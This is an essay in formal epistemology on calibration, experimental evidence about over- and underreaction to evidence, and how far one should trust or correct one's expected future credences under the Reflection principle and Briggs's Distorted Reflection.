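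*Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst 2021) gives an example in which rational credences are certain to be miscalibrated. An urn contains 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones. Someone will draw one coin and toss it 100 times, and you must state in advance, for each toss, your credence that it will land heads. The rational answer is 60% for every toss. But either all the tosses will land heads or none will, so you can be certain that you will be badly miscalibrated. If you saw the first toss before forecasting the rest, you would move to 100% or 0% and make no more mistakes.

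Yet in one sense you still expect to be calibrated. You have a credence of 0.6 that all the tosses will land heads and 0.4 that none will, so your expectation of the proportion of heads is 60%. Dorst (2020) gives the general reason in *Overconfidence in Overconfidence*. For any fixed list of claims q₁, …, qₙ, a Bayesian's expectation of the proportion that are true is her average credence, (1/n)(C(q₁) + … + C(qₙ)), where C is her credence function. This does not imply that she should be confident that the actual proportion will be close to that average.

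It also requires a list that you can identify now. For example, you know that none of "the answers I will get wrong" will be right, and that your average confidence in them will be above zero. So you should expect to be miscalibrated on that set, however rational you are. Picking out those answers requires looking at the outcomes first, which Dawid's condition on test sets forbids.

### Can calibration show that someone is irrational?

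Psychologists often treat poor calibration as evidence of irrational overconfidence. Dorst questions this inference and ran his own study. He asked 200 people which of two American cities, such as San Jose and Seattle, has the larger population, and how confident they were in their answer, from 50% to 100%. Their confidence averaged 75%, but only 45% of their answers to questions like this one were correct. In an earlier survey of several dozen people, reported in Dorst's 2020 draft, confidence averaged 64% and 44% of answers were correct.

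Tossing a coin would have got about half of the questions right, so a score of 45% suggests that what the test-takers knew about these cities tended to mislead them. The confidence scale also started at 50%, so even someone who gave every answer the lowest rating would have looked overconfident with that score.

Dorst separates three quantities: how confident people are, how often they are right, and how confident it would be rational for them to be. Calibration studies measure the first two and infer something about the third. He thinks this inference is sometimes legitimate. Suppose Calvin takes a geography test with questions drawn at random from a textbook, and only 60% of the answers he is 80% confident in are correct. Calvin knows more about his answers than we do, so if his evidence supported 80% confidence, we should have expected about 80% of those answers to be correct. The low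 score is therefore some evidence that he was overconfident.

The inference fails when we know something Calvin doesn't. If his teacher gave him an outdated textbook, he may be rational but wrong about a great deal. The choice of questions can have the same effect. Suppose a rational person is 75% confident of her answer on each of 100 pairs of cities, and gets 75 right. If a tester keeps the 25 questions she got wrong and just 20 of those she got right, she will be 75% confident but 44% correct on the resulting test. These are almost exactly the figures from Dorst's study, though the example does not show that his test-takers were rational.

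A test can be unrepresentative by accident. If we learn that most people did badly on a test, we know something they did not know when they answered, so we should expect even rational people to have been overconfident on it. On an unusually easy test, we should expect them to have been underconfident. Dorst therefore recommends predicting how far rational people would depart from perfect calibration on a given test and comparing real people with that prediction. This standard is fairer but harder to apply, because it requires estimating what the test-takers' evidence supported, which nobody observes directly.

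Dorst advises us to "use calibration for deliberation, not for evaluation". A bad record can help someone do better next time even if she was not irrational. But if most of Ann's 90% claims turn out to be false, it matters whether the cause is her updating, her prior or bad luck. She could find out more by comparing how well calibrated her card and her felt credences are on the same representative set of questions. If the card is well calibrated and her felt credences are not, the trouble is in her updating, and she has a reason to follow the card. If both are equally bad, the card won't help her.

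## How do people misweigh evidence, and do they foresee it?

If Ann has no record of her own updates, she has to use other people's to judge how likely she is to overreact. Since the 1960s, psychologists and economists have studied how people update, mostly with problems in which the experimenter supplies all the numbers. The correct answer then follows from the laws of probability, so these experiments avoid the main difficulty with Dorst's calibration study, namely that nobody observes what the test-takers' evidence supported.

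### Conservatism and base-rate neglect

The standard experiment uses two bags of poker chips, one 70% red and 30% blue, the other 70% blue and 30% red. The experimenter picks a bag by tossing a coin, shows the participant a chip drawn from it, and asks how likely it is that the chip came from the mostly red bag. A red chip should move her from 50% to 70%, but people usually stop short of that, a tendency known as conservatism or underinference. A 2019 survey by the economist Daniel Benjamin covered 500 sets of trials like this from 21 papers. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) reports his conclusion that "Underinference is by far the dominant direction of bias".

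People also tend to give too little weight to what they believed before the evidence came in, which is called base-rate neglect. Economists often estimate both errors with one equation:

log(posterior odds) = α × log(prior odds) + γ × log(likelihood ratio)

The odds of a claim with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For someone who conditionalizes, α and γ both equal 1. Conservatism means γ is below 1, overweighting the evidence means γ is above 1, and base-rate neglect means α is below 1.

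Base-rate neglect can make a person overreact to news. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin point out in *Base-Rate Neglect* (2019) that it also makes beliefs too moderate on average, and that supportive evidence may even weaken a belief. Suppose someone is 90% confident that the bag is the mostly red one, so her odds are 9. She then sees a red chip with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Her odds should rise to 13.5, or 93%. If α is 1/2, she instead multiplies 1.5 by the square root of 9, which gives odds of 4.5, or 82%.

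Ann's odds on the second flip start even, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so base-rate neglect in this sense can't explain a jump to 0.9. She would have to overweight the first flip, which is the opposite of what Benjamin's survey found people usually do.

### Weak and strong evidence

The older experiments mostly used fairly strong evidence. Whenever participants saw a single chip, at least 60% of the chips in each bag were of its main colour. Augenblick and colleagues suspected that people would overreact to weaker evidence. They showed 500 online participants one card from either a green or a purple deck, and asked how likely it was to have come from each. One deck had mostly spades and the other mostly diamonds, with the majority ranging from barely over 50% to about 95%.

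Nearly everyone moved in the right direction, but not by the right amount. If a card's strength is measured by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, people treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as only about two-thirds as strong. They switched from overreacting to underreacting as the majority rose past about 64%. On the best-fitting curve, a card that should move someone from 50% to 55% moves her to about 56%, and one that should move her from 50% to 90% moves her to only about 83%.

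A second experiment, with 500 more people, varied the starting probability of the green deck between 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and found the same pattern, with the crossover at about 68%. In the third, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning after it made or missed a shot. A first-quarter shot is weak evidence of who will win, and the fans gave these shots about 1.6 times the weight they deserved. They gave fourth-quarter shots less than two-thirds of the weight they deserved. The benchmark was a calculator built on past games, which is less certain than the arithmetic of card decks. Still, it is reassuring that the pattern held in a setting the participants knew well.

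Augenblick and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that people can tell which way evidence points but have only a rough idea of how strong it is. Knowing this, they adjust their estimate towards a typical strength, and so overestimate weak evidence and underestimate strong evidence. In support of this, the effect was larger in people who had less practice at the task, scored lower on a test of reflective thinking, or gave more erratic answers. The explanation doesn't cover evidence so weak that people ignore it, or evidence whose direction they can't work out. When they can't work out the direction, they should tend to underreact.

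A first head should move Ann from 1/2 to 2/3, as would a card from a deck with a two-thirds majority. This falls between the two crossover points, so a typical person would end up at 0.66 or 0.67 according to the curves from the two card experiments, which is almost exactly right. To reach 0.9, Ann would have to treat the flip as more than three times as strong as it is. Some participants overreacted to cards of every strength, so she can't rule this out, but she has no reason to expect it from the average responses. If she instead saw eight heads in a row, which do justify 0.9, these experiments suggest she would be more likely to stop short, because people underreact to strong evidence and react less to several cards than to one card as strong as all of them together.

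### Being unsure of one's own answer

Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, asked people how much they trusted their own reasoning. They gave 500 participants problems with two bags of coloured balls, in which the starting probability of a bag ranged from 1% to 99%. After each answer, participants said how certain they were that the best possible answer was within one percentage point of theirs. Enke and Graeber call the shortfall from 100% cognitive uncertainty, and it was above zero for 93% of answers.

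The less sure people were, the closer their answers were to 50%. When the correct probability was 10 points higher, answers were on average about 7 points higher if people had no doubt and about 5 points higher if they had 50% doubt. From no doubt to 50% doubt, the weight on the starting probability (α in the equation above) fell from 0.69 to 0.43, and the weight on the evidence fell from 0.37 to about 0.27.

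These weights can make someone overconfident even though she gives the evidence too little weight. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test for it is right 90% of the time, whether or not the patient is ill. A positive result should raise a patient's credence that she is ill to about 8%. With the weights for 50% doubt, she would arrive at about 20%, because she underweights the rarity of the disease even more than the test result. Neth's patient, who makes too much of a positive result, may be making this mistake.

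Enke and Graeber tested whether difficulty causes the pull towards 50% by replacing some of the numbers in the problems with arithmetic expressions. Participants reported 48% more doubt, and their answers moved closer to 50%. This suggests that part of what looks like a fixed bias is a response to difficulty and should shrink when the problem becomes easier.

The evidence in these problems was never weak, since at least 65% of the balls in each bag were of its main colour. Augenblick and colleagues asked a similar question about certainty in their second card experiment, and found signs, with limited statistical support, that less certain people overreacted more to weak cards. Doubt may therefore pull people towards the response they would give to typical evidence, rather than always making them cautious, and that response can be stronger than the evidence at hand deserves.

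### Guessing a cause and predicting an outcome

In most of these tasks, people infer a hidden cause, such as which bag the experimenter chose. Ann wants to predict an outcome, and people seem to respond to evidence differently when they do that. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, compared the two in the same setting. Participants underreacted to signals when they inferred the underlying state and overreacted when they revised their forecasts of the next outcome.

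A person can infer too little from evidence and still make a forecast that is too strong. Suppose a coin has either a 75% or a 25% chance of landing heads, the two are equally likely, and the first flip lands heads. Her credence that the coin favours heads should now be 75%, and her credence that the next flip will land heads should be 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or about 63%. She might be only 65% confident that the coin favours heads, which is too low, but predict the next flip as though she were certain of it. Her forecast would then be 75%, which is too high.

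*Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) reviews research on surveys of economic and financial forecasts made outside the laboratory. These mostly show overreaction, but with more underreaction when the forecast is for the near future or the quantity changes slowly. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) argues that limited attention and processing capacity should make people overreact in complex environments.

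Ann therefore has some reason to expect that she will overreact, because her task is a forecast. But the evidence doesn't justify a general rule that later credences will be too extreme. Someone inferring a cause from strong evidence is more likely to update too little. Following a card that lists her present conditional credences would correct that error too, by making her more confident than she would otherwise be.

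### Testing beliefs by how much they move

Outside the laboratory, we rarely know how much a piece of news should change someone's beliefs. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test that doesn't require knowing this. It uses the idea that someone who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be becoming more certain.

Let π be a person's credence in a claim now, and π′ her credence after the next piece of news. Her movement is (π′ − π)². Her uncertainty is π(1 − π), which is 1/4 when π is 1/2 and zero when she is certain either way. Her movement minus the fall in her uncertainty equals (2π − 1)(π − π′). A Bayesian who is certain that she will conditionalize expects π′ to equal π on average, so she expects this difference to be zero. The same is true of every later step, so over any period her expected total movement equals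 her expected total reduction in uncertainty, whatever kind of news she might receive.

In Ann's case, the claim is that the second flip will land heads. She starts at 1/2 and ends at 0 or 1 when she sees it land, so her uncertainty always falls by 0.25 in total. The table gives her expected movement if she conditionalizes, is sure to overreact, or is sure to underreact. The expectations use her own prior, which gives the two flips a 2/3 chance of matching.

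| Credence in a match after the first flip | Movement at the first flip | Expected movement at the second | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 (conditionalizes) | 0.0278 | 0.2222 | 0.2500 |
| 0.9 (overreacts) | 0.1600 | 0.2767 | 0.4367 |
| 0.55 (underreacts) | 0.0025 | 0.2358 | 0.2383 |

If she conditionalizes on a first head, she moves by 1/6, and 1/6 squared is 0.0278. She then has a 2/3 chance of moving up by 1/3 and a 1/3 chance of moving down by 2/3, which gives an expected movement of 0.2222. If she jumps to 0.9 instead, she has a 1/3 chance of moving down by 0.9. All of the excess appears at the second flip. As Augenblick and Rabin note, a step from exactly 1/2 cannot reveal an error, because 2π − 1 is then zero. The table also shows that moving to 0.55 is much harder to detect than moving to 0.9, since it leaves the total only slightly below 0.25.

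If Ann has a 1/4 chance of overreacting, her expected total is about 0.297, or 19% more than it should be. Augenblick and Rabin found a similar excess in real forecasts. More than 3,000 people continually updated their probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and on average their beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. People whose beliefs moved a lot on one event tended to move a lot on others, which suggests that some people are prone to excess movement. Ann therefore has a reason to give more weight to her own record, if she can get one, than to the average for everyone.

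Augenblick and colleagues applied the test to the probabilities implied by betting on about 260,000 sporting events and by roughly 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500 share index. Movement in these probabilities generally exceeded the reduction in uncertainty when the outcome was far off and news was not very informative. The excess disappeared or reversed close to the end, when news was more informative. This matches the card experiments, though market prices reflect traders' attitudes to risk as well as their beliefs.

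Excess movement does not prove that someone failed to conditionalize. If Ann conditionalizes every time but all the coins are fair, her average total will be about 0.306 instead of 0.25, though only her prior is at fault. Augenblick and Rabin also show that base-rate neglect and overweighting the evidence both produce excess movement from a single signal, so we can't infer from an excess alone which of them caused it. We also can't learn much from a single trial. Even if Ann jumps to 0.9 and turns out to be wrong, her total is only 0.97. Augenblick and Rabin's bound for rejecting, with 95% confidence, the hypothesis that someone is Bayesian is 2.69 for a single sequence of beliefs starting at 1/2, although they think the true cutoff is nearer 1.31.

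Random error in reported beliefs can also make a rational agent look as though it overreacts, as *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) shows in applying the test to agents built on language models. If each report misses the agent's real credence by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, every step adds 0.02 to the measured movement. Ten steps add 0.2, nearly as much as the total movement expected from a Bayesian who starts at 1/2 and ends up certain. The errors don't add to the measured reduction in uncertainty, because they bias the starting and final uncertainty equally.

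Augenblick and Rabin accept that large errors inflate the result, but suggest that such errors may be a departure from rationality worth detecting. That is right if Ann's credences themselves change at random, because she is then failing to conditionalize and has reason to prefer her card. But if she only reports her credences carelessly, she hasn't updated badly.

### Do people see their errors coming?

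The experiments described so far measure what people come to believe, but modesty is about what they expect to believe. *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification* (Bohren and Hauser 2024) separates the two. An agent's updating rule gives the credence she will actually adopt after each thing she might learn. Her belief forecast gives the probabilities she assigns beforehand to the credences she might later have. Errors in the updating rule are retrospective biases, and errors in the forecast are prospective biases.

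Suppose Ann will move to 0.9 after a first head and 0.1 after a first tail. She forecasts 2/3 or 1/3 if she is naive about this, and 0.9 or 0.1 if she is sophisticated. But someone who thought a single flip really was that informative would also forecast 0.9 or 0.1, without expecting to make a mistake. To tell the two apart, we would also have to ask them what credence a first head would justify. Sophisticated Ann would answer 2/3 and the other person 0.9.

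Economic models can easily obscure this distinction. Bohren and Hauser show when an updating rule and a forecast are together equivalent to conditionalizing under a wrong theory of how the evidence arises. The forecast must average to the agent's present credence, and the credences she thinks possible must be the ones she could actually reach. Sophisticated Ann meets both conditions, since 0.9 and 0.1 average to 1/2. But the equivalent agent, who believes the flips have a 90% chance of matching, would have no reason to write "2/3" on a card. The model reproduces Ann's forecast and updating but leaves out her modesty.

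Models of biased updating often don't specify how the agent expects to update in future. Benjamin and colleagues assume that a person who neglects base rates expects to use Bayes' rule. If people are generally like this, most of them are less modest than they should be. But this is an assumption of the model, so it isn't evidence that people are like this.

In a 2022 experiment, Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann compared people's forecasts of their own updating with how they actually updated. Participants worked at a task and learned from their own past behaviour. According to Bohren and Hauser, they showed no bias in interpreting what they had learned, but beforehand they had underestimated how much they would learn. This is almost the reverse of Ann's worry, and it suggests that a person's forecast of her own updating also deserves some doubt.

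Cognitive uncertainty is less direct evidence about whether people foresee their errors. People evidently know that their answers may be off, but in Enke and Graeber's belief task the correlation between their doubt and the size of their error was only 0.17. Participants were not asked whether their answers were too high or too low. They also reported their doubt after each answer, so it was doubt about a present credence, which is closer to Jane's situation than to Ann's. Someone might doubt most of her answers without knowing which way her next update will go wrong.

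Misweighing evidence also differs from failing to conditionalize. The card experiments compare people's answers with the correct ones, not with the conditional credences they held beforehand. A participant might think before the draw that a certain spade would justify 60%, when it would really justify 55%. If she then sees the spade and says 60%, she has followed her own conditional credence, and writing it down beforehand would only have preserved the mistake. If Augenblick and colleagues' explanation is right, this could be common, because the strength of a card is as hard to judge before the draw as after it.

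So the experiments give Ann stronger reason to think that she might misjudge evidence than that her later judgment will be worse than her present one. To test the second claim, researchers could ask each participant what credence a given card would justify, what credence she expects to have after seeing it, and, once she has seen it, what her credence is. A gap between the first and third answers would be a failure to conditionalize, and the second answer would show whether she foresaw it. Ann would probably answer the first question well, because she can calculate 2/3 from the rule of succession. Someone who has to judge the strength of a rumour or a medical symptom by feel has less reason to trust what she writes on her card.

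## How far should an expected future credence move you now?

Ann will find it hard to write a card when the evidence will be a rumour or a symptom that she has to judge by feel. But she may still know something about her future credence. Suppose she learned today that tomorrow she will be 0.9 confident of heads on the second flip, without learning why. This would be evidence about the coin, since it suggests that the first flip will land heads. How much it should move her depends on how much she trusts the process that will take her to 0.9.

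### Reflection

Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, defends the simplest answer, which is that she should trust it completely. He first proposed this principle, Reflection, in 1984. Write Cr₀ for an agent's present credences and Cr₁ for her credences at some later time. Then Reflection is the requirement that

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

for every claim A and every number r. If Ann is sure that she will be 0.9 confident of heads tomorrow, she should be 0.9 confident today.

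Usually she won't be sure. By the laws of probability, her present credence in A is an average of her credences in A conditional on each later credence she might have, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she obeys Reflection, this average equals her expected later credence:

Cr₀(A) = Σ r × Cr₀(Cr₁(A) = r)

The conditional form implies this expectation form, but someone can satisfy the expectation form for a given claim while violating the conditional form, because errors can cancel in an average.

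To show the appeal of such principles, van Fraassen imagines a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news and updates the figure the next morning. If the forecaster's procedures guarantee that the morning figure will be below 20% whatever data arrive overnight, then 50% can't be the best available estimate of that figure, which is what a viewer needs when deciding that evening whether to plan on an umbrella. Van Fraassen concludes that a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may come to have, a principle he calls General Reflection. In 1984 he had relied on a Dutch book argument, but by 1995 he preferred not to rest the principle on bets.

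Van Fraassen derives the conditional form from General Reflection, which he applies to a person's estimates of every quantity. General Reflection looks much weaker, since Ann's present credence of 1/2 lies between 0.1 and 0.9, the most extreme credences she might have later. But it also constrains how she values a ticket that is void unless her later credence in heads is 0.9. If the ticket is valid, she gains $0.10 if the second flip lands heads and loses $0.90 if it lands tails. Her later self will value it at exactly zero, either because it is void or because the possible gain and loss balance at a credence of 0.9. Her present valuation must lie within the range of her later valuations, so it must be zero too. That requires her credence in heads, given a later credence of 0.9, to be 0.9. Ann actually thinks the chance of heads in that case is 2/3, so she expects to lose about $0.23 on a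 valid ticket.

An agent who is certain she will conditionalize on true evidence satisfies Reflection. Van Fraassen finds it remarkable that critics who had long accepted conditionalization objected only when he proposed Reflection. One explanation is that they had accepted conditionalization as a norm, whereas Reflection follows only if the agent is also certain she will comply with that norm. The counterexamples all involve people who have reason to doubt that they will comply or to doubt their future evidence.

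### A drug, a dinner and a magician

*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects the best-known cases. In one from Christensen, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. You are certain that you will take it within the hour. According to Reflection, you should already be 99% confident that you can fly.

In an example from William Talbott, you are eating spaghetti for dinner. You know that you will eventually forget this meal and remember only that you have spaghetti on about 10% of evenings. If you followed Reflection, your credence that you are eating spaghetti would be 10%, even with the plate in front of you.

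In Patrick Maher's example, you are 90% sure that Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin has landed. He is so eloquent that he will completely convince you of whatever he reports. Learning that you will be certain of heads should make you much more confident of heads, but not certain, because Persi probably knows the result but may be guessing. This case is the most like Ann's, since your later self will have good evidence and give it too much weight.

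Van Fraassen replies that Reflection applies only to opinions that will really be one's own. Someone who repeats what a hypnotist has planted in his mind is not expressing an opinion, any more than someone who talks in his sleep. When a person will still be in control, he should commit to changing his mind only for good reasons. Van Fraassen imagines a scientist who discovers that a dietary deficiency makes people materialists, and that his own diet will be deficient for the next five years. The scientist should resolve to distinguish his growing sympathy for materialism from his considered opinion, rather than predict his conversion as he might predict that his hair will turn grey. Similarly, people who forecast rain from the pain of their chilblains wait for more pain before predicting rain if their condition worsens.

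Van Fraassen suggests that a year after a meal you have forgotten, you should have an opinion about how often you ate a certain food, but none about whether you ate it on a particular day. This avoids the conflict but seems too strict. If someone offered you a bet on whether you ate it that day, 10% would be a sensible probability to use.

His defence also has trouble with people like Ann. If she feels 0.9 sure and corrects herself to 2/3, as the chilblain sufferers would, her considered credence is 2/3 and she has not violated Reflection. But she is afraid that she *won't* correct herself. She won't be drugged or hypnotized either, so it is hard to deny that 0.9 would be her own opinion. Van Fraassen allows later opinions to be careless and mistaken as long as the errors don't lead foreseeably away from the truth, but on the supposition that Ann will be at 0.9, her errors do lead that way.

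Beardman (2013) reports a general consensus that Reflection, understood as a principle about whose opinion has authority, does not bind agents who fall short of the epistemic ideal. Beardman agrees, but argues that Reflection is really about what it means to avow a belief. This view resembles the scientist's resolution, but it doesn't provide the number Ann needs, which is how much to discount a credence she has already admitted she might hold.

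### Two conditions for trusting your later self

Briggs keeps Reflection but adds an escape clause. Under Qualified Reflection, an agent should satisfy the conditional form for A if, for each finding B that she might learn, she is certain of two things:

1. If she learns B, her later credence in A will be Cr₀(A | B).
2. If she becomes certain of B, then B is true.

The first condition is immodesty about updating, limited to A. The second rules out false evidence. Briggs also assumes that the possible findings form a partition, that the agent knows her own present conditional credences, and that she can be certain that conditionalization is the right rule.

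Suppose that just two of the possible findings, B₁ and B₂, would justify a credence of 0.7 in A, and that the agent's credences in them are 0.2 and 0.1. By the first condition, her later credence in A will be 0.7 exactly when she has learned B₁ or B₂. By the second, she learns a finding only if it is true. Since exactly one finding is true, supposing that her later credence will be 0.7 amounts to supposing that B₁ or B₂ is true. Her credence in A on that supposition is

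(0.7 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1) / (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.7.

The same reasoning works for any number of findings. Each term in the numerator is r times the credence in a finding, so r factors out and the remaining sum cancels with the denominator. An agent who meets both conditions therefore cannot violate Reflection without violating the laws of probability.

LSQ could break either condition, depending on how it works. If it makes you jump to a credence of 0.99 that your evidence doesn't support, you can't be certain of the first condition. If it makes you hallucinate a voice from the clouds announcing that you can fly, you can't be certain of the second, even if you might reason perfectly from what you think you heard. Ann satisfies the second condition because she will see correctly how the first flip lands, but she doubts the first condition.

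Luc Bovens's example of a small-town scientist is harder. You believe that you have strong evidence for a ground-breaking hypothesis, but you also know that most small-town scientists justifiably come to doubt their discoveries within three months. According to Briggs, if you are certain that you will conditionalize on true evidence, then your credence in the hypothesis, given that it will fall to 0.01, should already be 0.01, even though the contrary evidence has not yet arrived. This seems right, because the existence of strong evidence against a hypothesis is itself evidence against it, even before you have seen the details. LSQ is different because your later confidence would not come from any evidence about flying.

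### Subtracting the expected overshoot

Qualified Reflection applies only to an agent who is certain that both conditions hold. Briggs therefore works out how much an agent should correct a later credence that she only partly trusts.

Suppose that an agent's later credence in A will be r. Various findings could have led her there. For each finding B, let W be the case in which B is true and her later credence in A is r. Her present credence in A, given W, is Cr₀(A | W), so in that case r is too high by r − Cr₀(A | W). The expected overshoot, D, is the average of these differences, weighted by how likely each case is given that she ends up at r:

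D = Σ [r − Cr₀(A | W)] × Cr₀(W | Cr₁(A) = r)

D is negative if r is too low on average. The weights add up to 1, so the average of the first term is just r. The average of the second term, by the laws of probability, is her credence in A given only that she ends up at r. So D = r − Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r), and rearranging gives the principle that Briggs calls Distorted Reflection:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D

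The proof uses only the laws of probability, so the equation holds for every coherent agent, however badly she expects to update. For the same reason, she cannot use it to determine what she should believe unless she has an independent way to estimate D. Briggs compares it to Bayes's theorem, which is useful because it breaks a hard-to-judge quantity into parts that are easier to judge. An agent usually thinks that, given B, her later credence is no further evidence about whether A is true. Cr₀(A | W) then equals Cr₀(A | B), the number she would write on a card.

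In the magician example, if you end up certain of heads, Persi must have reported heads. There is a 90% chance that he knew, a 5% chance that he guessed correctly and a 5% chance that he guessed wrongly. So on the supposition that you will be certain of heads, your credence in heads now should be 0.95, and D is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05.

In a second version, Persi speaks slowly when he knows the result and quickly when he is guessing, but you will believe him either way. When you become certain of heads, 90% of the time he spoke slowly and your certainty is justified. The other 10% of the time he spoke quickly and you should have stayed at 1/2. D is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5, which is again 0.05. Briggs concludes that it makes no difference how finely we divide the evidence. That is true of the correction, but the division would matter to someone writing a card. "If slowly, 1; if quickly, 1/2" is better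 advice than "if you feel certain, 0.95", because you can't work out from a later feeling of certainty how fast Persi spoke.

In the LSQ case, suppose no possible evidence could justify 99% confidence, and that your taking the drug has no bearing on whether you can fly. Then D is 0.99 minus your present credence, so the corrected credence is exactly your present one. In the hallucination version, a later credence of 0.99 might come from a real voice, so it is some evidence that you can fly. Say you think there is a 1 in 100 chance that you will take the drug and, independently, a 1 in 10,000 chance that you will hear a real voice. Your credence that you can fly is 0.99 given a real voice and 0.001 otherwise. Learning that you will be 99% confident should then raise your credence from about 0.001 to about 0.011. The increase is small because the drug is a much more likely cause of your confidence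 than a real voice.

### Ann at 0.9

Ann will be 0.9 confident of a second head only if she sees heads and overreacts. Conditional on that, her credence in a second head is 2/3, because she regards her overreaction as irrelevant to how the coin will land. So D is 0.9 − 0.667, or about 0.23, which is also what she expected to lose on the ticket. The table gives the correction for each credence she might have after the first flip, with ε still at 1/4.

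| Ann's later credence in a second head | Her present credence that she will have it | Overshoot (D) | Her present credence in a second head, given that she will have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1/8 | 0.233 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 3/8 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1/3 | 3/8 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.1 | 1/8 | −0.233 | 1/3 |

She can trust a later credence of 2/3 or 1/3 completely, since she would reach those numbers only by conditionalizing. The correction at 0.9 would be the same even if ε were one in a million, because ε affects how often she reaches 0.9 but not what reaching it is evidence for. The low probability of misupdating is therefore no reason to trust an extreme credence that she could reach only by misupdating.

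Ann's overshoots after heads and after tails cancel in her expected later credence, so she satisfies the expectation form for this claim but violates the conditional form at 0.9 and 0.1. If she were prone to overreact only to heads, she would violate the expectation form too. Her expected later credence would be about 0.529, but she should not raise her present credence to match, because subtracting the average overshoot of 0.029 gives 1/2.

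Spohn (2023), *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, shows that if the expectation form also covers claims about one's own credences, and one always knows one's current credences, then it implies the conditional form. Ann's fault does show up in such claims. One example is "the second flip will land heads and I will be 0.9 confident of it". Her present credence in this claim is 1/8 × 2/3, or about 0.083, but her expected later credence in it is 1/8 × 0.9, or about 0.113.

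Spohn also proposes a different remedy for the counterexamples, in which the agent judges whether the change from her present opinion to her later one is favourable, like learning, or unfavourable, like forgetting or getting drunk. She should adopt the later opinion now if the change is favourable and keep her present one if it is unfavourable. This works for LSQ and for the spaghetti dinner. But Ann's change combines good evidence with a bad reaction to it. On the squared measure of accuracy, she expects a later credence of 0.9 to be less accurate than staying at 1/2, so if she judged the change as a whole she would stay at 1/2 and ignore the fact that the first flip landed heads.

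Spohn acknowledges the problem and suggests treating a mixed change as two changes, one good and one bad. He says that when someone receives evidence while impaired, she can rely on neither her later opinion nor her prior. She would have to ask what she would have concluded without the impairment, and he leaves a general account of this to others. Distorted Reflection answers that question for an agent who still has her prior conditional credences, but not for Bradley's David, who no longer knows what his evidence supports.

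### Undoing a regular error

Ann's jump to 0.9 amounts to counting the first flip about 3.2 times. Seeing heads should double her odds on a second head, from 1 to 2, but a credence of 0.9 means odds of 9, which is 2 to the power 3.17. In the equation from the experiments on updating, her γ is 3.17 and her α is 1.

If the multiplier γ is always the same and she knows it, she can undo the error. She divides her later odds by her prior odds to find the factor by which the evidence moved her, raises that factor to the power 1/γ, and multiplies her prior odds by the result. Suppose a patient starts with a 10% credence that she is ill, so her odds are 1/9. A positive test should triple her odds, which would take her to 25%. If she counts the test twice (γ = 2), she multiplies her odds by 9 and ends up at 50%. To correct this, she takes the square root of 9, multiplies 1/9 by 3, and gets 25%.

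A regular error like this loses no information, because every later credence corresponds to one correct credence. Ann could therefore write a card based on how sure she feels instead of what she sees: "if you feel 90% sure, act as though you were 67% sure". Unlike her original card, this one would cover evidence she hadn't thought of. But she would have to remember her prior and know how her errors vary with the strength of the evidence. No single multiplier would have corrected the errors in the card experiments of Augenblick and colleagues, but the average curve they found always rises, so the correct credence could still be worked out from the reported one. On that curve, someone who feels 83% sure after seeing a card should be about 90% sure.

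Some errors cannot be undone because the resulting credence carries no information about the evidence. LSQ, for example, takes people to 0.99 whatever their evidence. Other errors are ambiguous because different evidence can lead to the same credence. Suppose Ann might reach 0.9 on the next flip either by overreacting to one head or by responding correctly to eight heads in a row. Given that she reaches 0.9, she thinks the two are equally likely. Then D is half of 0.233, and her best estimate from the 0.9 alone is about 0.78. This is too high if she saw one head and too low if she saw eight. A card keyed to the evidence would give her the right credence in both cases.

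### Correcting from a track record

So far Ann has worked out D from her own prior, but she could also estimate it from experience. Roush proposes a rule for doing this in *Second Guessing*. If your credence in a claim is n, and you believe the claim's objective probability when you have that credence is z, you should change your credence to z.

In Roush's example, an eyewitness to a murder is 95% confident that John did it. She then learns that psychologists have found eyewitnesses to be much less reliable than people assume. If she concludes that witnesses like her are right 70% of the time, she should lower her confidence to 70%. The justification is the Principal Principle, that a person's credence should match what she takes the objective probability to be. The rule can also raise her credence if she learns that people like her are underconfident.

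Roush states the rule for an agent's present credences, where it runs into a problem. If the witness is certain both that her credence is 0.95 and that such credences are right 70% of the time, then her credence given both is still 0.95, not the 0.7 that the rule requires. Roush accepts that the rule seems to be coherent only for agents who lack perfect knowledge of their own credences. The problem is related to the one Dawid's forecaster faced when she tried to correct her forecasts from her record. Ann avoids it when she applies the rule in advance, because she isn't yet certain what her later credence will be.

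If Ann's prior is right, Roush's rule will give the same 2/3 when applied to a long record of the days when she says 0.9. The rule's main advantage is that if all the coins are fair, it will give about 1/2, which corrects the mistake in her prior as well as her overreaction. But the record has to be long. After 20 such days, a true rate of 67% could easily appear as anything from about 45% to 90%. The record may also lump together days on which she reached 0.9 for different reasons.

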